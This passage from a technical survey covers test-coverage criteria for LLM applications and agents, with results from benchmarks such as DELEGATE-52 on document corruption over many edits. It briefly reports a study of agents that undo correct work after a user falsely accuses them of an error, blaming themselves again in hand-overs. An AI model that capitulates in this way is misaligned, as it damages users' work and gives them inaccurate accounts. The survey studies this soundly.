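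The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the features. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), for example, alters images and questions together to test models that answer questions about pictures. Suppose there are five kinds of alteration at four strengths for the image, and the same for the text. If "image version" and "text version" are two features with 20 values each, 100% two-way coverage takes all 400 combinations. If kind and strength are separate features, making four in total, as few as 25 tests could also reach 100%.

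Pachl and Zaks (1993), in *Computation in an algebra of test selection criteria*, describe a general form for such criteria. The tester lists sets of inputs, and a suite is adequate if it includes at least one member of every nonempty set on the list. Empty sets are exempt because some combinations are impossible, such as a plain-text file with tracked changes. In their example, a text editor's replace command has 288 combinations of settings. Trying each of six search strings and each of two separators takes six tests, or twelve if every string must appear with every separator. They prove that finding the smallest adequate suite is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case.

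### Requirements in a prompt

Programmers increasingly describe what they want in a prompt and let a language model write the code. The prompt is then the closest thing to a specification, and its sentences can serve as the list of requirements. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and convert it to binary, or return −1 if n is greater than m. A model might write a program that leaves out the last requirement. A test with n = 1 and m = 5 runs every line of that program and passes. A test with n = 7 and m = 5 exposes the omission but does not increase statement coverage, because it runs no new line.

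Their criterion estimates which requirements each test addresses:

1. A parser splits the prompt into requirements, roughly one per sentence.
2. A language model reads the prompt and one test, and judges whether the test follows from the prompt. The tool records the model's surprise, −log p, where p is the probability of the token that means "yes".
3. The tool repeats this while steering the model's attention towards one requirement, so that the requirement receives about a tenth of the attention if it had less before.
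4. If the surprise falls by more than a small threshold, the test covers that requirement.
5. The score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

For instance, if steering raises p from 0.60 to 0.75, the surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.29. The idea is that attending to a relevant sentence helps the model recognise a test as correct, while attending to an irrelevant one distracts it. Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not reflect how a model reasons, and they had to tune the threshold on examples because steering adds noise.

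They evaluated the criterion on short Python tasks from two collections, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. Even after controlling for suite size, they found that suites with higher prompt coverage were more likely to detect faults. For suites of three tests, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 39 or 15 percentage points on HumanEval+, depending on the model that measured coverage, and by 7 or 9 points on LiveCodeBench. The effect was smaller for larger suites.

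In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-nano wrote more tests for faulty programs whose faults an initial test suite had missed. Its input was either the program with its unexecuted lines marked or the prompt with its uncovered requirements marked. As in the experiments of Hamidi and colleagues, a test could trigger a fault without detecting it if the expected output was also wrong.

| Guidance | HumanEval+, 88 faults: triggered / detected | LiveCodeBench, 68 faults: triggered / detected |
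|---|---|---|
| Unexecuted lines | 54 / 16 | 35 / 16 |
| Uncovered requirements | 81 / 43 | 52 / 39 |

Detection rose from 18.2% to 48.9% on the first collection and from 23.5% to 57.4% on the second. Part of the gain may arise because a model that reads faulty code might copy its mistakes into the expected outputs. In the first collection, the code-guided tests detected only 30% of the faults they triggered, compared with 53% for the prompt-guided tests. Copied mistakes would not explain why the prompt-guided tests also triggered more faults. But the experiment had no group that saw the prompt without any marks, so it cannot separate the value of the coverage measure from that of rereading the requirements.

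### Obligations in an agent's instructions

In *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?*, Si, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply requirement coverage to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. Alibaba Cloud gives agents written instructions, called Skills, for jobs such as deploying a web application. Si and colleagues derive a list of obligations from each Skill. Each obligation consists of an operation, the condition for it, the expected result, and the passages of the Skill that support the obligation.

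A test specifies the user's request, the initial state of the cloud resources, and the choices the user will make when asked. In one example, the agent must check for a suitable private network, ask the user whether to reuse it or create a new one, deploy an application, and confirm that people can reach it. A test in which a network exists and the user reuses it covers four of the six obligations: checking, selecting the existing network, deploying and confirming. It doesn't cover choosing a new network or creating it, so the Skill Test Adequacy score is 4/6, or 67%. Adding a second test in which the user chooses a new network raises the score to 100%.

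A test covers an obligation if every correct run under the test's conditions would fulfil that obligation. Unlike code coverage, the coverage score does not depend on what the agent did, so it would stay the same even if the agent skipped the final check. The oracle has to catch that mistake. Si and colleagues state that a full score does not prove correctness, since an agent can perform a covered operation unsafely or with the wrong parameters, and a weak oracle may miss the error.

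To build the list, three agents read the Skill independently and propose obligations. The process keeps every proposal, since an item that only one agent noticed may be real. Human reviewers then add, delete, merge or split items. Another agent proposes which obligations each test covers, and reviewers correct its answers.

Alibaba Cloud requires a score of 80% before a Skill can proceed to tests of whether agents succeed at the task. Of the first 157 Skills, 57 fell short on their initial assessment, although the median score was 91.3%. Reviewers also found gaps in 75 Skills that had passed. The process therefore finds untested instructions, which helps test writers. Si and colleagues did not measure whether closing the gaps exposed faults or how often reviewers agreed. They describe the 80% threshold as a release policy without a theoretical basis.

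### Choosing inputs that differ

If nobody has listed the requirements or kinds of input, a tester can still avoid running many near-duplicate tests. Adaptive random testing draws some candidates at random, measures how far each is from the nearest test already chosen, and runs the one that is farthest away. This is useful if failing inputs cluster, because a test close to a passing one will then probably pass too.

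For text, one measure of distance uses file compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

distance(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

Two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 130 bytes together have a distance of 30/120, or 0.25. They share much of their content, so the second adds little to the first.

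Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tried this on 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's input. They scored each method by how early failures appeared in the test sequence, on a scale where 100 is best and random order gets about 50. Compression distance averaged 53.5, a relative gain of 7.24% over random order. It scored 82.6 on a task about following directions, but fell below random order on 17 of the 46 tasks, in one case by 14 points. A distance based on the meaning of sentences scored 66.6 on a task about sorting encyclopaedia entries into categories, but only 26.1 on one about counting objects.

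Choosing a distance measure is thus another guess about which inputs the system treats alike, and a tester doesn't know beforehand which guess suits the task. The method also has no stopping rule, because there is always a next most distant candidate.

### Relations between outputs

The methods so far choose inputs but don't provide an oracle. Metamorphic testing provides a partial one. A metamorphic relation is a known relation between the outputs for related inputs, and a program that violates it must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer for either input. For the courier, a heavier parcel should never cost less than a lighter one. The original faulty program charges 12 euros for 9 kilograms and 5 euros for 10, so a tester can detect the fault without the price list. The oracle is only partial because a program that charges 12 euros for every parcel satisfies the relation but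 is still wrong.

Such relations suit tasks with many acceptable answers. If a tester changes a tenant's name throughout a lease, a summary of the lease should have the same content apart from the name. An edit followed by its reversal should restore the original document (see the next section). When outputs are random, one mismatch may be due to chance, so the tester has to compare several runs of each input.

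Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, observe that nobody can list every property a program must have, so adequacy can't be measured as a percentage of properties covered. To judge whether a test suite uses enough metamorphic relations, they start from a list of items to cover, such as the program's statements. For each item, some input must both exercise it and take part in at least k different relations. An item gets partial credit if the best input that exercises it takes part in fewer than k, and the score is the average over all items.

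In the paper's worked example, a program computes sines and cosines. Its relations include that adding 360 degrees to an angle leaves both values unchanged, and that the squares of an angle's sine and cosine add up to 1. Four inputs exercise seven of the eight statements, so statement coverage is 87.5%. With k = 3, the best input has one relation for two of those statements and two relations for the other five. The score is therefore (2 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3) ÷ 8, or 50%, which is lower than statement coverage because the outputs received little checking. (The paper prints 11/24 because it gives one statement 1/3 where its own formula gives 2/3.)

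Fu and colleagues report that higher scores usually went with better fault detection in experiments on seven programs with artificial faults. But k counts relations regardless of which faults they can reveal. It counts "heavier parcels never cost less" and "doubling the weight never lowers the charge" as two relations, although any program that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

### What nobody put on the list

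Every percentage in this section is relative to a list that someone wrote, and that list may be incomplete. Suppose a contract assistant has 20 written requirements and the tests cover 18 of them, so the score is 90%. If nobody wrote down five other requirements, including "follow earlier instructions about particular clauses", the tests cover only 18 of 25, or 72%, but the reported score is still 90%. Prompt coverage has the same problem, because it misses requirements that the user took for granted and left out of the prompt.

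The score can also reward a team for leaving out obligations. Adding a test never lowers the Skill Test Adequacy score, so it satisfies Weyuker's monotonicity axiom, but adding an untested obligation does lower it. A team that has covered 15 of 20 obligations fails an 80% threshold, but it can pass by finding a reason to delete two of the untested ones, since 15 of 18 is 83%. Si and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they warn that omitting an inconspicuous obligation creates false confidence. Removing items is harder with code coverage because the program determines what has to be covered, although code coverage also misses any requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

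The list is still worth having, despite these good reasons to distrust the percentage. A reviewer can check little in a tester's claim to have tried "a wide range of requests", but can notice that a written list has no item for contracts in two languages. Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many items both have missed. If one reviewer finds 20 items and another finds 18, with 15 in common, the second found three-quarters of the first one's items. If she found the same share of all items, the total is about 24, one more than the 23 the two found between them. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, which is a concern for Alibaba Cloud's three agents because they all run on the same model.

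Testers can also add an item to the list whenever a failure in use matches none of the existing ones. The new item keeps that failure from returning unnoticed but provides little information about other failures. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once programmers have corrected the faults a group of tests was meant to find, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance.

Fresh data gives a better check because it does not depend on anyone's imagination. A tester can take 200 recent requests that were not used to write the list and see whether each falls under some item. If six don't, the list misses roughly 3% of such requests. (The next section describes an audit of this kind for a list of failure types.) A sample of 200 will almost certainly miss something that happens once in 100,000 sessions, even if it would be disastrous. Hamlet and Taylor think testing can reach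 such failures only through deliberately chosen cells, so somebody has to think of the failures and write them down before they happen.

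## Coverage of conversations and repeated edits

Lists of requirements and input types mostly describe single requests. But someone who works on a contract all afternoon sends dozens of requests, and a failure may depend on their order or on something the user said an hour earlier. Testing for such failures requires using the whole conversation as the input.

Suppose a contract assistant can make 20 kinds of edit, such as renumbering clauses, converting a currency or shortening a passage. There are 20^20, or about 10^26, possible sequences of 20 edits, even ignoring differences in the contracts and the wording of requests. But there are only 400 ordered pairs of edits and 8,000 ordered triples. A session of 20 edits contains 19 pairs of neighbouring edits, so 22 well-planned sessions can cover every pair. Covering every triple takes 445 sessions.

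### States, transitions and sequences

Criteria for sequences usually start from a model with states and transitions. A small example is the document from the section on finite test sets, where a toggle (t) turns protection against edits (e) on or off. The usual criteria are:

- **State coverage:** the share of states that the tests reach.
- **Transition coverage:** the share of transitions that the tests take, where a transition is one input in one state.
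- **n-step sequence coverage:** the share of all possible runs of n consecutive transitions that the tests take.

A single toggle gives 100% state coverage, because the document starts open and becomes protected, but it doesn't test any edits. The session etet takes all four transitions. It still misses the faulty system from that earlier section, which ignores every toggle after the second. Even full two-step coverage can miss this fault. The sessions eet, tee, tet, tte and ttt include all eight two-step sequences, and the faulty system passes all five. The longer session ttte exposes the fault. In general, n-step coverage can miss any fault that takes more than n steps to appear. The W-method can rule out such faults, but only if the tester can bound the number of states.

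Nobody has a complete list of states for the contract assistant, but a tester can treat the most recent edit as the state. The transitions are then the 400 ordered pairs of edits. This ignores everything before the most recent edit, including earlier instructions. If the user says in the first turn not to change clause 4, and an edit in turn 15 changes it, the tester can't describe the failure as a pair or triple of neighbouring edits.

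The tester could instead count a pair as covered if one edit comes at any point before the other. A session with all 20 edits in some order covers 190 such pairs, and the same session in reverse covers another 190. Together they cover 95% of the 400 pairs, all except those in which an edit follows an earlier one of the same kind. Two such sessions cover at most 9.5% of neighbouring pairs. This criterion needs few sessions because each pair has to occur at only one distance. A tester can make it stricter by requiring several distances, such as one turn, ten turns, and far enough apart that the assistant has summarised the older turns.

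Testing every kind of edit equally often does not guarantee that every pair of successive edits is tested. *ChartEditBench* (Kapadnis, Baghel and colleagues, 2026) tests models on charts that a user changes five times in a row. It rotates 17 kinds of style change and 18 kinds of data change so that each appears about equally often, but it also alternates between style and data. If the alternation is strict, at most 612 of the 1,225 ordered pairs can occur in successive turns. No test would then change a chart's colours in one turn and its line style in the next, which users surely do.

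### Adequate parts, inadequate wholes

Testing each edit by itself would take only 20 items, but two of Weyuker's axioms explain why that is not enough. Her anticomposition axiom requires that, for at least one pair of programs P and Q where P's output is Q's input, some test suite is adequate for P, and the outputs P produces from it are adequate for Q, but the suite is not adequate for P and Q together.

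Suppose the assistant tidies a contract in two steps:

```
step 1: if there are more than ten definitions, move them to an appendix
step 2: if the contract is longer than five pages, delete the appendices
```

The specification allows the assistant to delete appendices but requires every definition to survive.

| Contract | Definitions | Pages | Step 1 | Step 2 | Definitions survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
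| A | 12 | 4 | moves them | does nothing | yes |
| B | 3 | 8 | does nothing | deletes appendices | yes |
| C | 12 | 8 | moves them | deletes appendices | no |

Contracts A and B follow every path through each step and both tests pass, but contract C exposes the fault. Path coverage of the two steps together requires a test like C. Branch coverage does not, because A and B already take all four branches. Weyuker showed that path coverage and mutation testing satisfy the axiom, but statement and branch coverage do not. A list of single edits has the same weakness as branch coverage, because a suite can exercise every edit on the list without trying any particular combination.

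Her antidecomposition axiom covers the opposite case, in which adequate tests of a whole program are not adequate for one of its parts. Her example is a program whose sorting routine only receives data that is already sorted. Tests of the whole program may be adequate even though they never require the routine to sort anything. Similarly, if an assistant always proofreads a contract before translating it, tests of the full process try the translation step only on proofread text. A company that later offers translation separately needs new tests for it.

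### Scripts and users who react

Real users respond to what the system does, but a script of 20 turns written in advance can't. If the user says "shorten the payment clause" and the contract has two, the assistant may ask which one. A user would answer, but the script moves on to the next edit. The test then includes a message that no user would send at that point and omits the answer to the assistant's question.

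Fixed scripts still have advantages. Every model receives the same instructions, and the tester can calculate the coverage of edit pairs before running anything. With a user who reacts, the tester can only count afterwards which pairs occurred. The tester must also choose which version of the document each turn starts from:

| Test design | Document at each turn | User's messages | What it can miss |
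|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected script | The correct version so far | Fixed | Damage that carries over from earlier turns |
| Chained script | The system's own last version | Fixed | Questions, complaints and corrections |
| Reactive user | The system's own last version | Depend on the outputs | Sequences that this user never happens to start |

### Round trips in DELEGATE-52

A chained script needs an oracle for every document it produces, and writing reference answers for long sessions is expensive. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided writing them by using reversible edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, comes from Microsoft Research and has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, Python code and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, 5 to 10 kinds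 of edit, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are related files that the edits do not need.

Each edit has a forward instruction and an inverse. For an accounting ledger, the forward instruction might be to split it into a file for each category of expense, and the inverse to merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so this is a metamorphic relation. The test works as follows:

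1. Give the model the document and a forward instruction.
2. In a new session, give it the result and the inverse instruction.
3. Compare the reconstructed document with the original.
4. Continue from the reconstructed document with another edit, until there have been ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2})

where s is the original document, ŝ_{k/2} is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. Each domain has its own similarity function. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and gives them weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg does not. A score of 75% therefore does not mean that a quarter of the words are missing. Nor does it mean that models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time", as IT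 Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* put it.

The method assumes that the model attempts the edits, because a model that returned every document unchanged would score 100%. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 check 12,409 individual edits, and it judged that models had attempted 93.8% of them at least in part. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to reverse and so may inflate the scores. The method also assumes that the inverse edit does not cancel an error in the forward edit. Every edit must also have an exact inverse, which rules out deleting a clause or improving the style. Some other edits become reversible if the model keeps a record, such as a separate file with the original order of the sections it rearranges.

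A high score shows that the content survived but doesn't show that the forward edit was good. The test also covers few pairs of instructions. Ten kinds of edit give 20 instructions and 400 ordered pairs, but only 100 of those pairs can occur as neighbours in a run of ten round trips, because each forward instruction is followed immediately by its inverse. For example, the script never splits a ledger and then converts the separate files to euros, as an accountant might.

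The scores also depend on the programs that compare documents. Laban and colleagues tried using GPT 5.4 as the judge instead. On about 4,600 harder comparisons, in which the two documents had similar lengths, the rank correlation between its verdicts and the programs' scores was only 0.47. GPT 5.4 tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. This is a good reason not to rely on a general-purpose judge. However, the comparison treats the programs' scores as correct, so it cannot reveal the programs' mistakes.

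### Does the first round trip predict the tenth?

After 20 interactions, scores had fallen by an average of 50 points across all 19 models and 25 points across the three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4. Laban and colleagues called a model "ready" for a domain if it still scored at least 98% at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain in which most models met it.

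A tester might hope to save time by running one round trip and raising its score to the tenth power, as if every round trip kept the same share of the content. The results for six of the models show how well this works:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
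| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 31% | 49.5% |

The prediction is too low for all 19 models, and by very different amounts. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip but finished nearly 16 points apart.

One likely reason is that some documents are much easier than others. Suppose that half of them survive every round trip intact and the other half lose 18% of what remains each time. The average after one round trip is 91%. Compounding that figure would predict 39% after ten, but the actual average would be 57% because the easy documents never lose anything. Most environments also had fewer than ten kinds of edit, so later round trips repeated edits that had already caused their damage.

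A short test is much better at ranking the models. Ranking all 19 by their first score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their last, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean identical orders. The figures from Laban and colleagues therefore suggest that one round trip is enough to separate weak models from strong ones. They are right that it cannot replace ten, and it is not enough to choose between two models with similar scores or to estimate how much of a document will survive.

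Most users would also see a less steady decline than the averages suggest. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points, and these failures caused more than 80% of every model's total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs, and had at least one by the tenth in 38.1%. About a third of the runs without a critical failure in the first round trip had one later.

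The chance of a first critical failure did not rise as sessions went on. For GPT 5.4, it was about 14% in the first round trip and 4% in the tenth, among runs that had not yet had one. This suggests that testers would find many critical failures in single round trips if they tried every edit on every document. It does not prove that long sessions are harmless in themselves, because the runs without an earlier failure probably had easier documents.

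The kind of damage affects which checks are useful. Missing content caused at least 70% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for the two Claude models, where most of the loss came from wrong or distorted content. An AI executive interviewed by IT Brew recommended counting words in documents that should not change. A word count would catch many of the weaker models' errors but miss a wrong figure in a ledger.

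### What made the damage worse

Laban and colleagues also varied the conditions of the test. For GPT 5.4, the results were:

| Comparison | Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | With | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| | Without | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Tools | Without | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| | With | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Document size | 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| | 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |
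| Variety of edits | One edit, repeated | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| | Several edits, in rotation | 94.7% | 66.9% |

Distractors lowered scores by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 after ten, so a tester who ran only one would conclude that they hardly matter. The effect of document size also grew, with each additional 1,000 tokens lowering scores by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. These size results come from one model and five domains, and single scores are noisy. A 6,000-token document scored 98.7% after the first round trip, higher than a 1,000-token one, but finished at 72.3%.

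The result for variety matters most for sequence coverage. Sessions that repeated one edit did far less damage than sessions that mixed several, with gaps of about 18 to 23 points for the other three models in this comparison. (GPT 5.4's final score for repeated edits is 88.5% in the paper's text but 87.1% in its table.) A long test session that repeats the same request is therefore a poor test. The experiment does not show that the order of the edits matters, because the mixed sessions also contained more kinds of edit. Separating the two effects would require running the same edits in different orders.

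All four models that had tools did worse, by an average of 6 points, although tools could have let them change a few lines instead of rewriting whole files. Laban and colleagues think one reason is that using tools gave the models two to five times as much text to read. They tested only basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and they say that better agent software might do better. An IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on* called language models "unreliable narrators" and was not surprised by the study's results.

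In an experiment with repeated edits over 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9% at the twentieth interaction to 58.7% at the hundredth. The losses slowed, but none of the four models' scores levelled off.

These results describe models released up to March 2026, and scores had been rising quickly. A November 2024 version of GPT 4o finished at 14.7%. Laban also told IT Brew that the benchmark is a stress test and that its scores "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction". Users often check and correct a document between edits, whereas the test carries every error into the next edit. On the other hand, every instruction in the test is complete and clear, unlike many real requests.

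### Starting from a corrected version

DELEGATE-52 uses a chained script, so it measures the total damage but cannot separate new mistakes from the effects of old ones. Separating them requires a second run in which every turn starts from the correct document. *MT-Web2Code* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with web pages.

They began with 102 finished pages and damaged each one in five steps. On 53 pages, each step removed a whole region, such as a navigation bar. On the other 49, each step introduced three small defects, such as a wrong colour or a duplicated element. The coding agent then had to repair the page in the reverse order. Because the tester knows what the page looked like before each step of damage, there is a correct answer for every turn. Scoring combines the repaired area with the rest of the page:

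score = 0.8 × accuracy inside the target area + 0.2 × preservation outside it

In the comparison, Kimi-K2.6 did about equally well at every turn when it started from the correct page, but its results became substantially worse over successive turns when it continued from its own earlier output. Li and colleagues made the tasks similarly difficult at each turn, so harder tasks should not explain the difference. They conclude that early mistakes carry over and grow. That is plausible, but mistakes left over from earlier turns could also lower later scores without causing new ones, for example by pushing the rest of the page out of position. The comparison also covers only one model.

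In the main experiment, how well the 13 agents edited the target area was a poor guide to how well they preserved the rest of the page. When fixing small defects, most agents kept at least 98% of the rest intact, even though the best repair accuracy was 79.5%. When rebuilding whole regions, no agent scored above 66% for preservation. Under the scoring weights, an agent could repair its target perfectly, ruin everything else and still score 80%. A tester checking edits to a contract would probably want to treat any change outside the requested clause as a failure.

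A team can compare the two runs to decide what to fix. If an edit fails even when it starts from the correct document, the problem is the edit. If it fails only in the chained run, something left by earlier turns caused the failure, and a check between turns might prevent it.

### Simulated users

Neither script includes a user who complains, asks a question or changes their mind. Paying people to hold thousands of test conversations is expensive, so a tester can have a second language model play the user. This model receives a goal and some facts, reads each reply and writes the next message.

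The tester can steer these conversations towards untested situations by describing each moment with a state vector, a short list of features. For the contract assistant, the vector might record the stage of work (drafting, revising or final check), whether an earlier instruction still applies, whether the last edit succeeded, and the user's reaction (satisfied, complaining with good reason, complaining without one, or changing their mind). That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48 states and at most 2,304 transitions, some of them impossible. After each batch of conversations, the tester counts the states that occurred and instructs the simulated user to aim for a missing one.

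*You're Right, Let Me Fix It (2026)* is about agents that damage correct work when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. Its test cases include agents that turn the accusation into a plan, agents that pass the unnecessary repair to another agent, and long sessions in which an agent blames itself again while wrapping up or handing over the work. In a long session, many turns can separate the accusation from the damage, so coverage of neighbouring turns alone could miss the connection.

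Simulated users may be clearer and more patient than real people, and they can forget their instructions. If a simulated user forgets that it asked for clause 4 to stay unchanged, it will not complain when the assistant changes the clause, so the tester needs to check the clause separately. Comparing simulated conversations with logs of real ones can reveal gaps. If users change their minds in 10% of real sessions but hardly ever in simulated ones, the tester can add more simulated sessions in which they do.

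### Checking a list of failure types

A tester can also list the ways sessions fail and make sure that the suite could detect each one. Laban and colleagues sorted failures into 11 types, including lost content, invented content, mathematical errors, duplicated content, changed order and "other".

Failed conversations that nobody used to write a list of failure types can show how complete the list is, just as fresh data can for a list of requirements. "Other" has to count as a miss, because otherwise every failure fits and the list looks complete whatever it contains. Two people should independently assign the conversations to types and check how often they disagree, since a list with vague types can fit every failure without helping anyone write a test.

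This audit includes only failures that somebody noticed. If an assistant changes one figure in a ledger and nobody catches it, that conversation is not in the sample.

### A list for multi-turn use

A defensible criterion for the contract assistant would include single edits, combinations, earlier instructions, user reactions and long sessions. With ten kinds of standing instruction and five types of contract, the list might be:

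| Items to cover | Number |
|---|---|
| Each kind of edit, starting from a correct contract | 20 |
| Each ordered pair of neighbouring edits, on the assistant's own output | 400 |
| Each kind of standing instruction, followed by an edit that could break it after one turn, after ten turns and after a summary | 30 |
| Each kind of edit, followed by acceptance, a justified complaint, a false complaint, a change of mind or a request to undo it | 100 |
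| A session of the maximum permitted length for each type of contract, with varied edits, a large document and irrelevant files | 5 |

The list has 555 items, and one session can cover many of them. The tester should repeat each session, because outputs vary between runs, and check the document after every turn, including the parts nobody asked to change. The section on failure rates gives the number of repetitions a numerical claim requires.

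The team should report each row separately. A suite that covers only the first two rows would score 76% overall, even though it contains no standing instructions, no complaints and no maximum-length sessions.

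## Coverage of long contexts

A model with a million-token window can accept about 300 contracts of 3,000 tokens each in one request, but it may still overlook the one clause that matters or count 40 late-payment penalties where there are 60.

*CorpusQA* (2026) measures this gap with questions about whole collections of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 on collections of 128,000 tokens and 50.7 on collections of a million, although both fit in its window. MiniMax-M1-80k, which also accepts a million tokens, scored 11.6 at that length. A tester therefore cannot take the size of a model's window as evidence that it handles inputs of that length well. These models date from 2025, so their scores don't indicate what the best current models can do.

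### A grid of 900 cells

A long text can be difficult for reasons other than its length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) also lists distracting text and the amount of computation a task needs, and notes that many benchmarks make some of these harder but not others. A tester can make such gaps visible by writing out a grid. For the contract assistant, it might have these axes:

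| Axis | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Total length in tokens | 8,000; 32,000; 128,000; 512,000; 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Position of the relevant text | Start, one quarter, middle, three quarters, end | 5 |
| Relevant passages | 1, 2, 8 | 3 |
| Distracting text | Unrelated, same subject, almost identical to the relevant text | 3 |
| Task | Find, combine, count, edit | 4 |

This gives 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 900 cells. Ten runs per cell, each with a different text, make 9,000 runs. The runs average 336,000 tokens, so the model would have to process about 3 billion tokens, 60% of them in the million-token runs.

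Even this grid is simplified, because it treats the position of several relevant passages as the middle of the group. If each passage could fall in any of five zones, there would be 5 arrangements for one passage, 15 for two and 495 for eight, and the grid would grow to 30,900 cells. A few cells also make no sense. If the task is to count every item in a text, nothing in the text is a distractor, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out.

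The best-known long-context test, which Kamradt introduced in 2023, measures whether a model can retrieve one sentence (the needle) placed at various depths in a long text (the haystack). It covers 25 cells of this grid, or 2.8%. Those cells include every length and position, but only with one relevant passage, unrelated distracting text and a retrieval task. The test does not include editing tasks, or cases such as a contract that contains both the current payment clause and a superseded draft of it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) notes that a needle is easier to find when it is unrelated to the text around it.

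With the same effort, the tester could choose 25 cells in which every value on each axis appears with every value on each other axis. Those cells would cover all 158 pairs of values, while the needle test covers 58. They would still leave 875 cells empty, and could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a million tokens, a clause in the middle and an almost identical clause elsewhere.

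### What long-context evaluations have found

Early evaluations concentrated on position and the number of needles. Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* that models used information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information at either end. RULER, from 2024, varied the number and difficulty of the needles. Several later tests that *Distractor-Aware Truncation* describes fill other parts of the grid:

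| Evaluation | What the model reads | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| BABILong | Short reasoning problems spread through book text, up to a million tokens | Reason from the scattered facts |
| MRCR v2 | A long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times | Reproduce the reply to one particular request |
| GraphWalks | A list of connections in a network | Carry out a search through the network |
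| Oolong | Many labelled items | Combine information from across the items |

MRCR v2 is the benchmark closest to the contract assistant's work. A user who has asked for five redrafts of the payment clause may want the second one back, and the assistant has to distinguish it from four almost identical drafts.

NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, keeps the single needle but avoids words that appear in both the needle and the question. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model must connect the two without a matching word to search for. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares two small open models on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task. The figures are percentages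 of correct answers:

| Model and task | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, question answering | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 | – |

For both models, changing the task at 4,000 tokens lowers the score by about 50 points, far more than lengthening the input from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens does on either task. A claim that a model "works up to 32,000 tokens" therefore means little without the task. The results also depend on the software around the weights. Adjusting how Qwen2.5-7B encodes positions based on the question raised its NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%. A team that changes such a setting has to rerun the grid.

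More recent designs try to separate the effect of context length from that of the evidence's position. *UNREAL* (2026) builds contexts of ten lengths from 8,000 to 100 million tokens and keeps the evidence for each question at the same relative positions, so that only the amount of distracting text changes. But test designers must still choose between fixing the evidence's relative position and fixing its distance from the question, because both can't stay constant as the text grows. The middle of an 8,000-token text is 4,000 tokens from a question at the end, while the middle of a million-token text is 500,000 tokens from it.

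*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to 15 lengths from 10,000 to a million characters. It tests each length with one needle, two needles, or two needles of which the second contradicts general knowledge. Models must also cite the sentences that support their answers. The citation requirement improves the oracle because a model could otherwise pass by guessing "Yuki" from a short list of names.

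### Between and beyond the tested lengths

Suppose a tester has scores only at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens and assumes that the score falls by the same number of points with every doubling of length. For all four rows of the table above, the predicted scores at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens are within 4 points of the measured ones. Interpolation works fairly well there because the averages decline smoothly. It is less reliable for a single document. In DELEGATE-52, a 6,000-token document scored higher after one round trip than a 1,000-token one.

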